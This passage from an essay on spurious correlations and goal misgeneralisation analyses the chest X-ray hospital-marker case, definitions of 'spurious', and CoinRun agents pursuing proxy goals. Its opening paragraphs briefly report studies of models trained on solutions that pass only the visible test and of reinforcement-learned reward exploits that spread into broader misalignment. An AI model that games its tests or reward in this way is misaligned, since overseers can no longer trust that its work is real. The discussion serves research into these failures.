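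The two traits are also compatible. An agent in the cheese maze has to choose between the corner and the cheese, at least for its next move, but a model can keep writing Spanish in capital letters without ever having to choose. Fine-tuning without an instruction usually produces both traits, so these experiments mostly measure which traits generalize, not which one prevails when they conflict.

The coding experiments involve something closer to a goal, because passing the visible test is an outcome and writing a solution that works only for that test is a means to it. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B base entirely on such solutions. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training. But it was imitating examples and never received a reward for passing a test.

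For reinforcement learning, Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit flaws in their reward and then became misaligned more generally. Telling the models that the exploits were acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, even when the models still learned the exploits.

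## A hospital marker in chest X-rays: whether spuriousness depends on deployment

In the experiments with Spanish and capitals, neither trait was the wrong one to learn until the researchers decided which they wanted. The confounding model's fourth claim is that the correlation between proxy and goal is a defect in the data that deployment exposes. We can test this claim on a well-known medical case, because researchers evaluated a trained network on data from a hospital system that was not in its training data.

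Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). They trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

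| New X-rays from | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network ranked the Indiana images no worse than it ranked those from either training hospital alone, so the fall in AUC from 0.931 on the mixed set to 0.815 on the Indiana images need not mean that it failed to generalise. The AUC on the mixed set also depends on comparisons between images from different hospitals, and identifying the hospital helps with those. More than nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the NIH, so ranking the mixed images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

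Zech and colleagues then varied how much the pneumonia rate differed between the hospitals. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and changed only how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
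| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Making the NIH the hospital with more cases had a similar effect. The networks evidently used the hospital more when it was more informative. They may also have learned less about lungs as a result, since the scores in Indiana fell. This is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

### The metal token

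In the usual version of this story, technicians place a metal token on the patient, and it shows up in the corner of the X-ray. The pneumonia detector supposedly learned to look for the token instead of signs of disease. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) and *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) both give roughly this version.

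Zech and colleagues found the token while studying a separate network trained to identify the hospital. That network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and heatmaps showed that the token strongly influenced it. But it didn't need the token, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They report no test of whether the pneumonia detector used the token. There is good evidence that the detector used the hospital in some way, though it comes from the detector's performance and not from changing the images.

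In what follows, "marker" means the token or any other trace of the hospital. A reconstructed causal graph is:

- hospital → marker
- hospital → pneumonia → cloudy lungs

This example fits the confounding model better than most of the games do. The hospital is a common cause of the marker and the disease, and the marker does not affect the disease. An accurate graph would also need an arrow from the hospital to the recorded diagnosis, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Part of the difference in recorded pneumonia rates between the hospitals may therefore come from the labels.

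An invented example shows when such a marker helps. Hospitals A and B each supply training data from 1,000 patients. All of A's X-rays have the marker, and none of B's do. Pneumonia is present in 40% of A's patients and 2% of B's. At both hospitals, the lungs look cloudy in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it.

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, a detector that uses only the lungs should flag every cloudy X-ray. A detector that also uses the marker should flag only cloudy X-rays with the marker, because a cloudy X-ray from B has a 14% chance of showing pneumonia. The table gives both detectors' errors per 1,000 patients, including at two new hospitals, C and D.

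| Hospital | Marker | Pneumonia rate | Errors, lungs only | Errors, lungs and marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | Yes | 40% | 140 | 140 |
| B (training) | No | 2% | 102 | 20 |
| C (new) | No | 40% | 140 | 400 |
| D (new) | No | 2% | 102 | 20 |

At hospital C, the detector that uses the marker flags nobody and misses all 400 cases. It also flags nobody at hospital D, but makes fewer errors there than the other detector. The marker's relation to pneumonia in the training data is the same whichever hospital buys the detector.

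### What researchers mean by "spurious"

The marker's correlation with pneumonia is spurious in the statistical sense at all four hospitals, since putting a token on a patient at B would not give them pneumonia.

Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang found 713 papers in a search for work on spurious correlations and shortcuts. They read 65 closely, some randomly sampled and some often cited, and derived four "pragmatic frames", or reasons for objecting to a correlation. They then applied these frames to the rest and discarded irrelevant papers, for a final sample of 287. A paper could use several frames.

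| Objection to the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't generalise to new data | 126 (44%) |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 (18%) |
| It isn't causal | 12 (4%) |

The last row may understate how many researchers have causes in mind. Bell and Wang classified the reasons that papers gave, and many papers define "spurious" loosely or not at all. Still, a reader who sees the word in a machine-learning paper can't assume that anyone has found a common cause.

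*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes the first objection. It divides the input into core features, whose distribution for a given label is the same in training and test, and spurious features, whose distribution for a given label differs. In the invented training data, the marker appears in 400 of the 420 X-rays with pneumonia. If only A and B use the detector, in the same proportions as in training, that share stays the same and the marker isn't spurious. The marker never appears at C and D, so it is spurious at both, although relying on it reduces the errors at D. Even the lungs could count as spurious under this definition, because Mount Sinai's generous labelling might make its "pneumonia" images look milder on average than other hospitals' images with the same label.

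Whether the marker is relevant depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its example is a network that sorts pictures of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is irrelevant if the network is meant to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if it is meant to classify them by where they live. Similarly, the marker is irrelevant to finding signs of disease in the lungs but relevant to estimating how likely a patient is to have pneumonia, since it indicates how common pneumonia is at their hospital. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, likewise hold that tasks are "always defined by humans" and not inherent to the data.

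If we judge whether the token is a spurious feature by comparing the detector with a person, the answer depends on whether we imagine that person with only the image or with everything a doctor normally knows. A radiologist wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from a token, but they know which hospital they work at, and doctors consider a patient's history and symptoms.

The definitions therefore disagree about the marker:

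| Spurious if the correlation | Used only at A and B | Used at C | Used at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isn't causal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isn't relevant to the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Is one a person wouldn't use | Depends on what they know | Depends on what they know | Depends on what they know |
| Is harmful | No, if all errors are equally bad | Yes | No, if all errors are equally bad |

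The opposite disagreement is also possible. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube. The correlation would be causal, since the condition leads to the treatment, and it might hold at every hospital. But the network would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

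*UNMASK* (2026) uses a much broader definition that counts any attribute that changes the probability of a label in the training data. Taken literally, this includes cloudy lungs. One advantage is that the method first looks for such attributes in the data, then separately tests whether the classifier relies on them.

### Would more hospitals help?

Some alignment researchers argue that training on more varied data isn't a sufficient remedy when an unobserved cause varies between places. In their version of the shorts example, shorts predict ice cream well in a sunny town and badly in a cloudy one, so a network that can't observe the weather learns an average of the two relationships, which may be wrong in both towns.

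The same thing happens with the invented hospitals if the images contain no marker. A cloudy X-ray means pneumonia 84% of the time at A and 14% at B. A network trained on both learns the combined figure, 68%, and more images from A and B only make that estimate more precise. Adding images from a third hospital changes the average but doesn't make it right for that hospital. According to this argument, the hidden cause has to be as common in the training data as it is where the network is used, or the data have to record where each example came from.

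*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates part of the problem with a simulation. One feature shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and its correlation with the outcome reverses in a second environment. In that environment, the error of an ordinary predictor rose about eighteenfold regardless of the number of training examples, while the error of a causal predictor hardly changed. All the training examples came from the first environment, so the simulation shows the limits of adding more data from the same environment but doesn't test whether more varied data would help.

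The X-ray results give some support for training on data from more than one hospital. On X-rays from Indiana, networks trained on data from the NIH or Mount Sinai alone had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756, while the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.815. The confidence intervals overlap, and the network trained on both also had more images, but there is no sign that adding the second hospital made performance worse.

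The marker identifies the hospital each image came from, which the network needs to learn separate figures for A (84%) and B (14%). The network goes wrong at C because it applies B's figure to every hospital without the marker.

Critics of the argument reply that a deep network can infer a hidden cause from its traces. The network that recognised hospitals from almost any part of an image supports their reply. The argument's proponents answer that passively collected data isn't enough to determine whether the network has inferred the right cause. A new hospital poses a simpler problem, because one unmarked X-ray isn't enough to determine whether it came from C, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, or D, where 2% do. A large batch would be enough, because about 38% of the X-rays would look cloudy at C and 11% at D. Each hospital could calculate its pneumonia rate from that share, provided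 that pneumonia looks the same everywhere.

Other critics point out that language models can read about causes, and that people also learn most of their science from books rather than their own experiments. Some expect larger networks to learn the true causal structure because it explains the data more compactly than a collection of unreliable patterns. The proponents consider such outcomes possible but speculative. Even if the critics are right about what a network can learn, the network may not use it when making predictions. A detector that had learned that hospital markers don't cause pneumonia would still score better in training by using them.

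Another reply is that trained networks often already contain reliable features, and that retraining only the last layer can get them to use these. This is more practical, but someone has to choose the retraining data, and that choice determines which features count as reliable.

### A goal that never fails

Suppose a CoinRun agent has learned to run to the end of the level, and people only use it on levels with the coin at the end. It collects as many coins as an agent that looks for them, so its behavior in deployment doesn't show that it learned a different goal. Its training data were accurate, as the data from A and B were.

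On a relative view, this agent's goal would become faulty only if people used the agent on other levels. Langosco and colleagues' definition fits this view, since it requires low reward in a new environment. The best argument for the relative view is that every agent would fail somewhere. An agent that seeks coins would do badly in a game with poisonous coins, and nobody counts that against it. Bell and Wang similarly argue that all correlations would be spurious if they had to hold in every possible distribution. We need some way to decide which failures matter, and a natural choice is to count those in situations the agent will actually meet. Protecting against other situations can also reduce accuracy. At D, ignoring the marker leads to 82 more errors per 1,000 patients.

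On an absolute view, the agent is already faulty, just as a smoke alarm with a dead sensor is broken even if the house never catches fire. The alarm is disposed to stay silent around smoke, and an engineer can discover this with a smoking match. The CoinRun agent's disposition to run past a coin is just as real, and researchers can discover it by moving the coin. This view suits designers, who have to judge an agent before they know everything that will happen to it. They also can't treat the deployment distribution as fixed, because the agent's actions help determine it. In the game with shields and monsters, for example, agents reached the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters themselves.

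The absolute view can also account for the poisonous coins. Poisoning the coins changes what the game rewards, but moving them doesn't, so an agent that runs past a moved coin still fails by the original reward rule. This explanation works for CoinRun but not for the maze with the yellow line, because no rule from training covers the gem.

A defender of the relative view can reply that we call the smoke alarm broken because smoke alarms are meant to detect fires. We don't call it broken for failing to detect burglars. The standard for whether it works still comes from a set of situations, even if those situations never occur.

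### Listing the interventions

As a compromise, designers could name a set of interventions instead of one deployment distribution. For CoinRun, the set might include moving the coin to any reachable place and extending the level past the coin. The agent's goal counts as faulty if any of these interventions makes the agent pursue the proxy instead of the coin. The designers don't have to know how often, or even whether, these changes will occur.

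Bell and Wang cite Arjovsky and colleagues, who want correlations to hold under "valid interventions", meaning changes to how the data arise that leave the outcome variable alone. They object that such interventions are hard to design because the causal graph is almost always unknown. Designing them is easy in a video game. For medicine, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) offers a checklist that doesn't require a complete graph. Under the checklist, developers ask clinicians which variables accompany an outcome only because of equipment or hospital routine, try to collect data in which these variables differ within every class, and test the system while changing them in a controlled way.

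Such a test can mislead in the X-ray case because most parts of the image besides the token reveal the hospital too. If developers erase the token from every image and the detector's scores stay the same, they might conclude that the detector doesn't rely on the hospital even if it does. A better intervention would be to X-ray the same patients with both hospitals' equipment, but this would be expensive and expose the patients to extra radiation.

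A list of interventions also omits how often each one occurs, so it can't show when a risk is worth taking. The detector that uses only the lungs does better in the worst case among the four hospitals, with at most 140 errors per 1,000 patients against 400 for the other detector. But if nearly all new hospitals resembled D, patients would be better off with the other detector. When designers know the deployment distribution well, they have good reason to use it. The list is more useful when they don't, as is usual for an agent meant to work in many places.

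The compromise is closer to the relative view than it may appear, because someone has to decide what goes on the list. Bell and Wang note that a "natural" change could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation may hold under one change but not the other. Two teams with different lists can therefore disagree about the same agent, as they could in the maze with the yellow line. Here too, they have to commit to their lists before the test.

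On this account, the fourth claim needs rewording. The CoinRun training levels are defective only relative to a list of changes that includes moving the coin. An agent could pass the test for every change on the list and then fail after one nobody had thought of. Someone who holds the absolute view would say that its goal had been faulty all along and that the list was too short.
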